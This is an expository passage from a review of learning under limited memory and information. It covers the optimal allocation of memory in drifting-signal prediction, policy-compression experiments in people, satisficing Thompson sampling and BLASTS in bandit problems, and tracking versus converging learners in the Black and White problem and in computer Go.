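Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, work out exactly what an agent should remember in a simple prediction problem. A hidden quantity θ drifts over time, and the agent receives a noisy reading $Y$ of it at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = a\,\theta_t + \omega_t, \qquad Y_t = \theta_t + \nu_t$$

For example, θ might be how far a river is above or below its usual level. The persistence $a$ is the fraction of this difference that remains after one step, ω is a random change in the level, and ν is the error in each reading. The agent estimates the current level and tries to keep the average squared error small. It may retain at most $B$ bits of information about all the readings it has received.

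An agent with no limit should use the Kalman filter, a standard method that combines each new reading with the previous estimate. It still makes an average squared error $M$, because the readings are noisy. An agent that remembers nothing can only guess that the river is at its usual level, and its error is Σ, the variance of the level itself. The avoidable error is therefore $\Sigma - M$. With $B$ bits, the best possible error is

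$$M + 4^{-B}(\Sigma - M)$$

so each extra bit cuts the avoidable error to a quarter. If the random changes and the reading errors both have variance 1, the two quantities are

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{1-a^2}, \qquad M = \frac{a^2-2+\sqrt{(a^2-2)^2+4a^2}}{2a^2}$$

Suppose the agent follows two rivers, one with persistence 0.99 and one with persistence 0.9. The slow river has Σ = 50.25 and $M$ = 0.62, so its avoidable error is about 49.6. For the fast river these values are 5.26 and 0.60, and the avoidable error is about 4.67. A first bit removes 37.2 points of error if the agent spends it on the slow river, but only 3.5 on the fast one. Information about the slow river remains the better use of memory until its avoidable error has also fallen to 4.67. This takes

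$$\tfrac12 \log_2\frac{49.6}{4.67} \approx 1.7 \text{ bits}$$

An agent with less than 1.7 bits should therefore ignore the fast river, and an agent with more should divide the bits beyond 1.7 equally between the two rivers.

| Total memory | Slow river | Fast river | Avoidable error left | With an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 17.1 | 27.2 |
| 1.7 bits | 1.7 bits | 0 bits | 9.3 | 16.7 |
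| 3 bits | 2.35 bits | 0.65 bits | 3.8 | 6.8 |

The agent should remember the fast river first if the designer considers an error about it more than about eleven times as harmful as an equal error about the slow one.

The best limited estimate is a scaled-down copy of the Kalman filter's estimate with noise added. With one bit for the slow river, the agent multiplies the filter's estimate by three quarters and adds random noise with a variance of about 9.3. It doesn't need to compute the filter's exact estimate first, because it can update its own noisy estimate from each new reading. Here the unlimited solution is a good guide to the limited one, unlike in the two identical-looking rooms, where the best agent without memory has to toss a coin. But the agent's predictions don't affect the river, whereas in control problems an agent's actions usually affect which situations it meets next.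 Wen and colleagues leave such problems to future work.

They also assume that the agent knows the persistence and the size of the noise, and they don't count storing these numbers or doing the calculation toward its limit. The limit is on the average amount of information, not the size of a physical memory, though they note that the two are nearly the same at large scale. Their proof covers any number of unconnected quantities, but for connected quantities it needs further conditions, which can fail. In a test with 100 connected pairs and 100 single quantities, the conditions failed when total capacity was small, so the best allocation in that case is unknown. When the conditions held, the pairs received more than twice as much capacity as the single quantities.

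How a fixed memory is divided also matters for agents that plan. Tamborski and Abel (2025), in *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simulated agent 500 units of memory to divide between a map of a corridor and a plan for reaching a goal in it. The agent's reward was highest when it gave roughly half to each, because neither is useful without the other. In a second experiment, they divided a small neural network between lasting knowledge and knowledge of the current task. The network earned about 0.3 points per step when a tenth of its units held lasting knowledge, and 0.2 when half did. In a larger network, every division earned about 0.3, so the allocation mattered only when memory was short.

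### Evidence from people

Anne Collins and Michael Frank published an experiment on this kind of limit in 2012. *Computationally Rational Reinforcement Learning*, by Fang and Sims (the cognitive scientist, not the economist), reports that 78 people learned which of three keys to press for each of several images. For each image, one key was always right and the other two were always wrong. Each person completed 19 blocks, each with two to six new images. People learned more slowly in blocks with more images, even though each image appeared 9 to 15 times regardless of how many images were in the block. A standard learning algorithm with a separate table entry for each pair of image and key would learn each image equally fast, however many there were.

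Collins and Frank explained the slowdown by the limits of working memory. Gershman and Lai instead treat it as policy compression, in which people give up some reward to use a simpler policy. They analysed a later version of the experiment, in which 49 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 36 healthy people completed 13 blocks. For each person and set size, they estimated the policy complexity and compared the reward earned with the highest possible at that complexity.

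People's rewards correlated strongly with the theoretical maximum, at 0.94 for the healthy group and 0.92 for the patients. The patients used simpler policies on average, but a single curve related reward to complexity in both groups. Gershman and Lai suggest that the patients' lower rewards may partly reflect a reasonable trade-off instead of an impairment. However, both groups earned less than the maximum, and the shortfall was larger for patients and for people with simple policies.

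The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone who learns the right keys in this task will both earn more reward and make choices that depend more on the image. A slow learner would score low on both measures without trading one for the other.

A limit on policy complexity also does not obviously make larger sets harder. With three keys, the choice of key can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information about the image, however many images there are. A person who makes perfect use of a 0.8-bit limit could answer correctly 97 per cent of the time with two images that need different keys. Accuracy falls to 84 per cent with three images that each need a different key, but it stays at 84 per cent with six images if each key is right for two of them. A list of the right keys grows from about 3 bits for two images to 9.5 for six, but policy complexity doesn't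 measure the length of that list.

Fang and Sims found this problem in the 2012 data. A model with a single weight on policy complexity did not reproduce the effect of set size. Fitting a separate weight for each set size could reproduce it, but did not explain why the weight should change. They therefore added a second penalty, for the information that a person's mental image carries about which picture is on the screen. This penalty grows with the number of pictures. In one of the two versions of this model, the total penalty levelled off at about 2 nats for large sets, as one would expect if people have a fixed capacity. But that version also had a separate weight for each set size, so the second penalty did not explain the effect on its own. By the usual measure of fit, the better version improved on the model without the second penalty by only about 0.4 per cent.

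The conference abstract *A rate-distortion theory analysis of human bounded rational learning* reports that a model that penalizes policy complexity fits the same data about as well as Collins and Frank's models. Both findings may be true, because a model can predict most individual choices well and still miss the difference between set sizes.

A better test is whether people's mistakes lean towards the common action, as the waiter's do. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, designed three tasks for this purpose and gave them to 200 people online. Each task had three images and three keys, and compared two conditions:

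- In the first task, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made a mistake on a rare image, they could press either of two equally bad keys, one of which was right for the common image.
- In the second, two of the images each had two keys that always paid. One of these keys also worked for all three images.
- In the third, people had either two seconds or one second to answer, and one key was right for two of the three images.

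The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by how much that difference varies between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Change | Policy complexity | Average reward | Preference for the frequent key |
|---|---|---|---|
| one image more common | no clear change | higher (0.34) | 0.25 and 0.15 |
| one key works for all images | lower (0.20) | higher (0.89) | 0.31 and 0.34 |
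| one second instead of two | lower (0.50) | lower (0.49) | 0.32 |

People preferred the frequent key in all three tasks, even where it had no advantage. The first two rows give separate effects for the two images where the theory predicts this preference. Under time pressure, people pressed the frequent key more often for the image where it was wrong, but made no more of the other mistakes Lai and Gershman checked. People with more complex policies also took longer to answer (correlations between 0.51 and 0.67). A standard learning model and a model with a separate working memory both predicted the opposite relation, and neither predicted the preference for the frequent key.

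These results support the theory's most distinctive prediction, but the preference for the frequent key is modest and has other possible explanations. A habit of repeating the most common key press would also favour that key, without any weighing of reward against policy complexity. Lai and Gershman acknowledge that habits may contribute, and that most people earned less than the best policy of the same complexity would have. They also point to evidence that people sometimes prefer complex policies, for instance in games with no explicit reward.

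### Whether a cost can explain any behaviour

A theory that can add a cost for anything may be able to explain everything. Whatever an agent does, one can imagine a cost that makes every other behaviour too expensive, and then the agent's behaviour is optimal. Limiting the theory to the cost of information doesn't remove this problem if the utilities are also unknown. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and suppose that the utilities are

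$$U(s,a) = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)}$$

Putting these into the solution at the start of this section gives the same policy, so any such behaviour, however foolish, is the best balance of reward and information for some agent.

The theory rules out much more once the utilities are known, as they are when an experimenter pays for correct answers. Suppose the waiter gets 98.4 per cent of coffee drinkers right, as in the best balance above, but also 90 per cent of tea drinkers. The factor $e^{1/\lambda}$ for the right drink is then about 15 according to the coffee drinkers' results, but about 38 according to the tea drinkers'. No single value of $\lambda$ gives both, so if the right drink is worth 1 point for every customer, this waiter isn't following the theory. An observer could still reconcile these results with the theory by supposing that tea drinkers matter more or are easier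 to recognise, but would need separate evidence for that.

The experiments have used this kind of restriction. Lai and Gershman fixed the payments and fitted one set of parameters to each person's behaviour in all three tasks. Fang and Sims showed that the theory can fail, since a single penalty on policy complexity did not account for the effect of set size. They then added another penalty, which is reasonable if further experiments test it, but adding penalties can also make a theory impossible to refute.

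The data don't always distinguish between versions of the theory either. In principle, a person with a fixed capacity should behave as if the price of information changed with the task, but Gershman and Lai found that a model with a constant price fitted people better. However, at the complexity people used, the ideal prices for different set sizes were almost the same, so the experiment provided little evidence for choosing between the two models. Lai and Gershman's later study did not settle the question.

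Designers of machines have an easier task, because they can measure the resources a machine uses instead of inferring them from behaviour. The solar panel's designer can subtract the electricity its computer uses from the electricity the panel produces. As with bounded optimality, though, finding the best policy also takes computation. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm requires the utility of every action in every situation and goes through all of them at each iteration. For large problems, Gershman and Lai replace it with a learning rule that subtracts a penalty for information from each reward as it arrives, but the objective does not include the computation used to run that rule.

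## Aiming at something that takes less information to learn

The waiter in the café could find out what any customer wanted by paying attention, but a learner in an unfamiliar environment has to try things, and each trial takes time and may turn out badly. When experience is scarce, the learner may get more reward by looking for a good option than the best one. This changes what the learner is trying to learn without changing the designer's objective.

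### Why Thompson sampling keeps trying new options

Researchers usually study this in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the same options and each choice affects only the next reward. Suppose a listener has a catalogue of a million songs. Each song's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and one play reveals it. After 100 plays, the listener has at most a one in ten thousand chance of having heard the best song, whatever method they use.

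In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) use a similar example to show how Thompson sampling fails. At each step, the method draws a quality for every song from the listener's current beliefs and plays the song with the highest draw. A song the listener has heard keeps its known quality, while each unheard song gets a random number. Even if the best song so far has a quality of 0.999, about a thousand unheard songs will get a higher number. The listener therefore plays a new song nearly every time, or every time if the catalogue is endless, and gets an average quality of 0.5.

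Russo and Van Roy's alternative is to settle for the first song whose quality is within some tolerance of the top of the scale. With a tolerance of 0.1, finding one takes ten plays on average, however large the catalogue. The table gives the expected total loss compared with hearing a perfect song every time. It assumes an endless catalogue and a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to 100 plays on average.

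| The listener settles for the first song | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| within 0.5 of the top | 25.5 |
| within 0.1 of the top | 9.1 |
| within 0.01 of the top | 25.4 |
| within 0.001 of the top | 45.5 |
| never (Thompson sampling) | 50 |

In general, Thompson sampling loses $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ in this problem, and Russo and Van Roy prove that a satisficing listener with a suitable tolerance loses at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. If the listener plays 10,000 songs on average instead of 100, Thompson sampling loses 5,000 and the satisficing listener loses at most 100.

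### Counting the bits

The two targets also differ in how much information they require. Naming the best of a million equally likely songs takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. Naming the first song within ε of the top takes

$$\frac{-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

bits, which is about 4.7 for a tolerance of 0.1. The numerator is the uncertainty about whether a single song passes, about 0.47 bits. Dividing by ε multiplies this by ten, the average number of songs up to and including the first that passes. The size of the catalogue doesn't appear in the formula, so the answer would be the same for a billion songs.

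The bit count understates how much experience the listener saves. The easier target takes about a quarter of the information to learn, but the listener reaches it after about ten plays, whereas being sure of the best song would require hearing almost all of the million songs. Each play gives about half a bit of information on which song is the first good one, but on average only about 0.00002 bits on which song is the best. Russo and Van Roy make this point when they compare learning with communication. Every bit takes the same effort to send through a channel, but a learner may need much more experience to gain some bits than others.

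### When one trial isn't enough

If a song's effect depends on the listener's mood, one play doesn't settle its quality. *Satisficing Thompson sampling*, which goes back to *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017), handles this by making each choice as follows:

1. For every song already played, draw a quality from the current beliefs about it.
2. Play the earliest of these songs whose drawn quality is within the tolerance.
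3. If no song qualifies, play a new one.

The method can stop choosing a song that started well if later plays disappoint. With a tolerance of zero, it is the same as ordinary Thompson sampling.

Russo and Van Roy simulated both methods on 5,000 random problems with 250 options and a tolerance of 0.05. Satisficing reduced the loss per step much faster early on, both when rewards were exact and when each reward was either 0 or 1. With exact rewards, Thompson sampling eventually finds the best option, after losing about 125 points. The satisficing agent loses only about 10 points during its search, but then about 0.025 points at every step. By a rough calculation, its total loss exceeds that of Thompson sampling after about 4,600 steps.

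A satisficing learner can also generalise from one option to another. In another simulation, a website chose among 400 advertisements for 50 steps. An advertisement's revenue depended partly on two features it shared with others and partly on the advertisement itself. Satisficing Thompson sampling earned 1.21 points per step, compared with 0.79 for a version that ignored the features and 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling, which used the features but looked for the best advertisement rather than a good enough one.

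### An agent that computes its own target

The designer of a satisficing agent has to choose its target, and one that takes less information to learn may be just as good. Suppose the listener aims for a random song within 0.1 of the top instead of the first such song. The average quality is the same, but learning this target takes only about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), because the listener doesn't need to know which good song comes first.

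Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, leave this choice to the agent. At every step, their agent looks for the target action $\tilde A$ that minimises

$$I(\mathcal{E};\tilde A)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar r(A^*)-\bar r(\tilde A))^2\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the unknown environment, $A^*$ is the best action in it, and $\bar r$ is an action's average reward. The first term is the information about the environment that the target requires, and the second is the square of how far its average reward falls short of the best action's. The designer sets only the weight β. This is the trade-off from the rate-distortion function, with the possible environments in place of the café's customers.

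Their algorithm, BLASTS (Blahut–Arimoto satisficing Thompson sampling), makes each choice in five steps:

1. It draws a number of possible environments $e$ from the agent's current beliefs.
2. For every action $a$ in every drawn environment, it computes the squared shortfall $d(a,e)$ from the best action there.
3. It runs the Blahut–Arimoto updates described earlier, starting with equal probabilities for all actions. The factor that favours better actions is now $e^{-\beta d(a,e)}$.
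4. It picks one of the drawn environments at random and samples an action from the probabilities for that environment.
5. It observes the reward and updates the agent's beliefs, so the next step may have a different target.

Suppose a famous chef has joined restaurant A or restaurant B, each with equal probability. A visit to the chef's restaurant is worth 1 point and a visit to the other is worth nothing, while a visit to restaurant C is always worth 0.9. Thompson sampling never starts with C, because C is not the best in either case. Learning which restaurant has the chef takes one bit of information, or 0.69 nats, and going there leaves no shortfall. Choosing C takes no information and leaves a squared shortfall of 0.01. BLASTS therefore aims at C whenever β is below about 69.

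With β at 30, the diner goes to C every night and never finds out where the chef is. This is sensible for a visit of up to five nights but a mistake for a longer one, because one dinner at A would reveal the answer and lose 0.5 points on average, while C loses 0.1 points every night. The weight β therefore has to depend on how long the agent can use what it learns.

### Two costs in one bound

Arumugam and Van Roy prove a limit on the expected loss over $T$ choices. If $\beta = T/\Gamma$, then for every possible target $\tilde A$,

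$$\text{Bayesian regret}(T)\;\le\; 2\sqrt{\Gamma\,T\,I(\mathcal{E};\tilde A)}\;+\;2T\epsilon$$

The first term is the reward lost while learning the target. It grows with the information the target requires, measured in nats, and with Γ. Γ is an upper limit on the ratio of the square of the reward the agent expects to lose relative to the target in one step to the information it gains about the target in that step. The second term is the reward lost by settling for the target, where ε is the target's typical shortfall (the root of the average squared shortfall). The agent incurs this loss at every step, so the second term grows in proportion to $T$, while the first grows only with the square root of $T$.

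The designer doesn't have to know which target gives the lowest limit, because the bound holds for all of them at once. But the factor of 2 in the first term weakens it. Thompson sampling's own bound has no such factor, so BLASTS has a better guarantee only if some target needs less than a quarter of the information that the best action needs. In their 2023 review, Arumugam and colleagues remove the factor for a closely related algorithm:

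$$\text{Bayesian regret}(T)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,|A|\,T\,R(D)}\;+\;T\sqrt{D}$$

$R(D)$ is the least information that keeps the average squared shortfall at or below $D$. When $D=0$, the limit on total shortfall is at most that of Thompson sampling. For the two hundred restaurants and 10,000 dinners discussed earlier, the limit for Thompson sampling is about 2,300 points. Aiming at a random restaurant within 0.05 of the best lowers the limit to about 1,990.

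This is a modest gain because the number of options, $|A|$, is still in the formula. With a million songs, the bound would be useless for any realistic number of plays. Russo and Van Roy prove a much stronger result for endless catalogues. They show that, for a satisficing target, Γ depends on how rare good songs are rather than on the number of songs. With an average of 10,000 plays and a tolerance of 0.1, their bound allows a loss of about 1,890 points for learning and 500 for settling, while Thompson sampling loses 5,000. A modest target therefore helps mainly by reducing the points lost per bit learned, and less by reducing the number of bits needed. Russo and Van Roy also prove that no algorithm can do much better on the hardest problems of this kind.

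### How BLASTS performed

Arumugam and Van Roy compared BLASTS with Thompson sampling on problems with up to 250 options, each with an average reward between 0 and 1. Rewards were either 0 or 1 in one set of problems (Bernoulli bandits) and varied around the average with a variance of 1 in the other (Gaussian bandits). They ran each setting ten times, drawing 64 environments per choice and allowing at most 100 rounds of updates.

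With β close to zero, BLASTS chose almost at random, and with a very large β it behaved like Thompson sampling. With many values in between, it settled on a good but suboptimal option sooner than Thompson sampling found the best one. With some values, it found the best option faster than Thompson sampling. Arumugam and Van Roy's explanation is that if the tolerated shortfall is smaller than the gap between the best option and the second best, only the best option is good enough, but the agent's target along the way still takes less information to learn.

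That gap is unknown in advance and shrinks as options are added. If each option's quality is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the gap averages 1/11 with 10 options and 1/251 with 250, so the square of the average falls from about 0.008 to 0.000016. A β that is strict enough for 10 options may be far too lax for 250. To keep their plots readable, Arumugam and Van Roy also left out some of the settings they tried. The results therefore show that good settings exist, but not that a designer could have picked one beforehand.

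They also tested a version that sets β automatically. It estimates how much the agent currently gives up to gain a unit of information and sets β to the inverse of that estimate, so β rises as the agent resolves its uncertainty. With 50 options, this version clearly improved on Thompson sampling when rewards were 0 or 1, but only slightly when they were Gaussian.

In the 2023 review's further simulations with 10 options, every fixed β of 100 or less was too low, so the agent kept losing reward at a steady rate. With 1,000 options, the first targets that BLASTS computed had a smaller shortfall than those of satisficing Thompson sampling for the same amount of information.

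In the review's three-option simulation, mentioned in the previous section, the agent's behaviour changed with the penalty on information. The agent explored like Thompson sampling when the penalty was less than about 0.1 points per nat. Between 0.1 and 10 points, it gave up the worst option first and then the middle one. Above 10 points, its choices became increasingly random. In the middle range, the agent can stop exploring altogether even though its beliefs about the options are still quite uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. It favoured the best-looking option less strongly when the options were closer in expected value or its beliefs were more uncertain.

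### Tasks with many steps

In most problems an action also affects which situations come next, so the agent has to learn more than one good action. The standard extension of Thompson sampling, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, draws a complete environment at the start of each run and follows the optimal policy for that environment until the run ends. The method's implicit learning target is the whole environment, including details that make no difference to the choice of actions.

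Arumugam and colleagues describe a method in which the learner aims for a simplified model of the environment instead. The error of a simplification is how much it changes the Bellman update, which adds the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state. An office robot's model could leave out the colour of the carpet without error, since the colour affects neither the cans nor the battery. If the model had to give the right update for every policy and every way of assigning values to states, only the true environment would qualify, so the designer specifies which policies and values matter.

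The expected loss over $K$ runs of $H$ steps is then at most

$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,K\,R(D)}\;+\;2KH\sqrt{D}$$

where $\bar\Gamma$ again limits the cost of information. Even a small error can matter in long runs. If $\sqrt{D}$ is 0.01 and a run has 100 steps, the second term allows a loss of 2 points per run. The method also assumes that the agent can compute the optimal policy of any simplified environment, which the reviewers call implausible for large problems and for animals.

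In his Nobel lecture, which Russo and Van Roy cite, Herbert Simon distinguished between looking for the best solution in a simplified world and looking for a satisfactory solution in a more realistic one. The method with simplified environments does the first, and BLASTS does the second.

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) implemented posterior sampling with language models in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*. One model writes a plausible guess about the environment, a second acts as if the guess were true, and a third updates a written summary of what is known and how uncertain it is. In the word game Wordle, the guess is about the hidden five-letter word. Naming that word takes at most 23.5 bits, and the agent doesn't need a separate record of what playing each word would lead to in each game position.

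The agent explored more effectively than three other designs based on language models. In a problem with random transitions between states, its loss kept growing steadily with GPT-4o, but with o1-mini it was about as low as the classic algorithm's. Performance still got worse as such problems grew, because the models planned poorly. The Wordle target shows that a good description can greatly reduce what an agent has to track, but it doesn't test satisficing, because the hidden word completely determines the best play and an agent loses nothing by aiming at it.

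### Objections

BLASTS uses more computation to learn from less experience. With 250 options, 64 drawn environments and 100 rounds of updates, it may compute 1.6 million probabilities for a single choice, while Thompson sampling makes one draw per option and picks the highest. BLASTS must also store beliefs about every option in memory. This tradeoff is worthwhile when each trial is expensive, as in testing medicines, but not when an agent has little time to compute. Satisficing Thompson sampling needs much less computation because it only makes draws for options it has already tried.

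The designer still has to set the trade-off, either as a tolerance or as β. To use the formula $\beta=T/\Gamma$, the designer must know how long the agent will act and how much reward it will give up to gain information. In one series of simulations, Russo and Van Roy used a tolerance of $3/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.25 for about 150 choices and 0.016 for about 36,000, but they chose the number 3 somewhat arbitrarily. One number is easier to supply than a complete target, and any designer who cares about time has to decide how much it matters. But the number is hard to choose well without knowing the problem.

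The methods also depend on the agent's initial beliefs. If a listener believes that song quality goes up to 1, but nothing in the catalogue is above 0.8, the listener will never find a song within 0.1 of the supposed top. If the listener's beliefs about different songs are also independent, hearing worse songs will never lower the standard, and the search will go on forever. The bounds exclude this case by assuming that the true environment is drawn from the agent's beliefs.

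A more basic objection is that the best action hasn't gone away. BLASTS measures a target's shortfall from it, and regret does the same for the agent's performance. Satisficing may even be optimal for the problem the learner really faces. With a discount factor γ, the listener should keep a song of quality $z$ if playing it forever is worth at least as much as trying one new song and then keeping the better of the two. The borderline case satisfies $2z = 1+\gamma z^2$, which gives

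$$z=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\gamma}}{\gamma}$$

or about 0.909 for γ = 0.99. No other way of choosing songs has a lower expected loss, so a listener with unlimited computing power would also settle for the first song above 0.909.

On this view, Thompson sampling goes wrong by aiming at the best song instead of the best way to use a limited number of plays. A perfect reasoner could work out the best plan for learning and would stop exploring at the right time without a satisficing target. But Arumugam and Griffiths note that this calculation is usually intractable, even in the simplest kinds of environment. A satisficing target is then a substitute that takes less computation, and one can judge it by the reward it brings.

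Some problems also have no best action to compare with. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, describe one in which the agent may select any finite set of items from an endless list. Each selected item adds its value to the reward, and the values average −1 with a standard deviation of 1. About 16 per cent of items have a positive value, so any selection can be improved by adding more of them. Thompson sampling draws a possible value for each item and selects every item whose drawn value is positive. From a million untested items, it would select about 159,000 and lose an average of one point on each.

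An agent that considers only the first hundred items avoids this failure, but even if it knew their values, it could earn at most 8.3 points per step on average. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent can keep improving by applying Thompson sampling to a list that it gradually lengthens. Since there is no optimum to compare with, they measure the agent's progress by the minimum information needed to earn its current level of reward. They acknowledge that the method may be fragile in practice because the designer has to set the schedule for lengthening the list. Their proof also assumes that the world stays the same while the agent learns.

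## Continuing to adapt instead of converging

Most of the learners described so far should eventually settle on something, such as a policy, a program or a good enough song. Some researchers think that a limited agent in a large world should never settle, and should instead keep adjusting an approximate solution to suit its current situation. They call this tracking. Engineers have long used tracking for things that change, as when a radar follows an aircraft. These researchers make the less obvious claim that tracking can also be better than settling in an environment that never changes.

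### A fixed world where fixed predictions fail

Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, illustrate this claim with what they call the Black and White problem. An agent wanders at random and occasionally looks at the colour of the place it is in. Before each look, it has to predict how likely it is to see black. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, gives the details of her version, the Half-Moon World. Twenty places form a ring, with ten black places in a row and then ten white ones. The agent can't sense which place it is in, and it can store only one number, $w$. Its predicted probability of black is

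$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

The loss is $-\ln y$ if the agent sees black and $-\ln(1-y)$ if it sees white, so confident mistakes are expensive. After each look, the agent updates its number:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(s - y)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for black and 0 for white, and α is the step size.

A converging learner gradually shrinks α towards zero, so $w$ settles and the agent makes the same prediction forever. Half of all looks show black, so the average loss of a constant prediction is $-\tfrac12\ln y-\tfrac12\ln(1-y)$. This is lowest at $y=\tfrac12$, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69, and more experience cannot reduce the loss below that.

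A tracking learner keeps α large. Suppose α is 4, $w$ starts at 0, and the agent sees black three times and then crosses into the white half.

| Look | Predicted chance of black | Colour seen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | black | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | black | 0.13 |
| 3 | 92% | black | 0.08 |
| 4 | 94% | white | 2.85 |
| 5 | 27% | white | 0.32 |
| 6 | 11% | white | 0.12 |

The mistake at the fourth look adds about as much loss as four looks with a constant prediction. But if the agent looks on half of its steps and moves on the others, only about one look in 17 shows a different colour from the one before, so the small losses in between more than offset the large loss from each mistake.

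Koop measured the average loss for many step sizes, using 30 runs of 200,000 steps for each. The table compares her results with those of an agent that remembers only the last colour and knows how often the next look will match it. That agent's figures and the rate at which the colour changes follow from the random walk.

| Steps spent looking | Looks that differ from the last | Best constant prediction | Best tracking (step size) | Last colour, known odds |
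|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 0.69 | 0.10 (8) | 0.10 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.69 | 0.24 (4) | 0.22 |
| 20% | 13% | 0.69 | 0.45 (4) | 0.39 |

The tracking agent comes close to the values in the last column without any information about the ring. However, Koop found the best step sizes by trying them all, and with a very large step size the agent did worse than a constant prediction.

Tracking works here because the agent usually sees the same colour as last time. Koop calls this tendency of experience to stay similar over short periods *temporal coherence*. If the colours of successive looks were independent, any prediction other than 50 per cent would lose more than 0.69 on average, so the agent would do better to settle on 50 per cent. When the agent looks rarely, its last observation is often out of date, so Koop also tested an agent whose stored number shrinks towards zero at every step,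 which moves its prediction back towards 50 per cent. This clearly reduced the loss when the agent looked on 20 per cent of steps, but didn't help when it looked on 80 per cent.

The comparison covers only learners limited to the same single number, $w$. A converging learner that also received the last colour as an input could settle on two predictions, 94 per cent after black and 6 per cent after white, and would do slightly better than the tracking agent in the middle row. The converging learner does worse in the Black and White problem because it can store the last colour only in $w$, which it has stopped changing.

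### Learning the current game of Go

Sutton and colleagues also tested tracking in computer Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory and each other's stones. Their program, RLGO, adds up a learned weight for each small pattern of stones on the board and converts the total into a probability of winning. A pattern's weight doesn't depend on the rest of the board, so it can be right on average but wrong in a particular game.

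In Koop's example, it is Black's turn. A black stone in the centre is usually valuable, so a program that has learned from many games plays there. In this position, that move lets White kill Black's group of stones. Black wins by playing in the corner, which is usually a poor move but here gives the group two "eyes", empty points that make it impossible to capture.

The experiment used a five-by-five board. For each game, the converging program first played 250,000 practice games against itself, then kept its weights fixed. The tracking program began each game with random weights and played 10,000 practice games from the current position before every move. Since a game on this board is usually decided within 25 moves, the tracking program usually had less practice in total. The programs played 200 games with each of three sets of patterns.

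| Largest pattern | Pattern variables | Tracking wins as Black | Tracking wins as White | Computing time per game, tracking | Computing time per game, converging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 75 | 82% | 43% | 3.5 min | 10.1 min |
| 2 × 2 | 1,371 | 90% | 71% | 5.7 min | 13.8 min |
| 3 × 3 | 178,518 | 93% | 80% | 9.1 min | 22.2 min |

The wins as White are more impressive, because Black can always win on this board with perfect play. Tracking's advantage grew as the patterns became more detailed, though more detail might be expected to reduce it. Koop suggests that when the patterns were single points, even the tracking program may not have been able to tell good moves from bad ones.

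The tracking program did all its computing during the game, while the converging program had finished learning before the first move. Practising from the current position is also a form of planning. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage came from temporary weights and how much from computing at the right moment, though for a program with little memory the two go together.

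It also doesn't show that a program should forget everything between games. Koop reports that David Silver later tested three versions of RLGO against the weakest level of GnuGo, an open-source program. A version with only long-term weights won 5 per cent of its games, one with only temporary weights won 18 per cent, and one with both won 32 per cent. With more practice games per move, the combined version won 57 per cent of 200 games against GnuGo at full strength.

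### Learning how fast to learn

A tracking agent needs a suitable step size, and the right one depends on how quickly its situation changes. Sutton and colleagues' third result concerns an algorithm called IDBD (incremental delta-bar-delta), which adjusts the step size from experience. It writes the step size as $\alpha = e^{\beta}$ and changes β after each prediction:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \mu\,(s-y)\,h$$

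Here μ is a small constant and $h$ is a fading record of recent changes to $w$. If the new error has the same sign as the recent changes, those changes were too small, so the step size grows. If it has the opposite sign, the agent probably overshot, so the step size shrinks.

IDBD had a large long-term effect in the Black and White problem, but only a small effect in a similar problem where the learner should converge. This makes sense because the step size mainly affects how soon a converging learner converges, while it keeps affecting a tracking learner's predictions for as long as it learns. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) proposes adapting step sizes in each part of what an agent learns. The agent can then learn more slowly about the parts of its environment that seem stable, and speed up again when they start to change.

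### The big world hypothesis

The Black and White agent is small because Koop gave it only one number to store. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued in 2024 that real agents are similarly limited. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their big world hypothesis that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, wrote in its 2023 summary of a talk by Javed that such an agent cannot represent the optimal policy even with infinite data.

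Javed and Sutton argue that bigger computers won't remove the limits on an agent's capacity, because the world it has to deal with grows too. Better sensors deliver more data, and other agents also get better computers. A trading program with twice the memory gains little if its competitors have doubled theirs.

They conclude that an agent that can't store the right action for every situation should keep learning while it acts, so that it can use its memory for the situations it currently meets. Its learning algorithm should also use little computation. An algorithm that needs ten times as much computation per weight as another can train a network only a tenth as large on the same machine, and in a big world the lost size may matter more than the better algorithm. Javed also showed in his talk that algorithms that work well for networks with more weights than they need can fail for networks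 that are too small for their problem.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis of Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which holds that different AI models represent reality in increasingly similar ways as they grow. If that is right, an agent trained in a good enough simulation might not need to learn any more in the real world. But if the world is too big to simulate, the agent has to keep deciding what to remember and what to forget.

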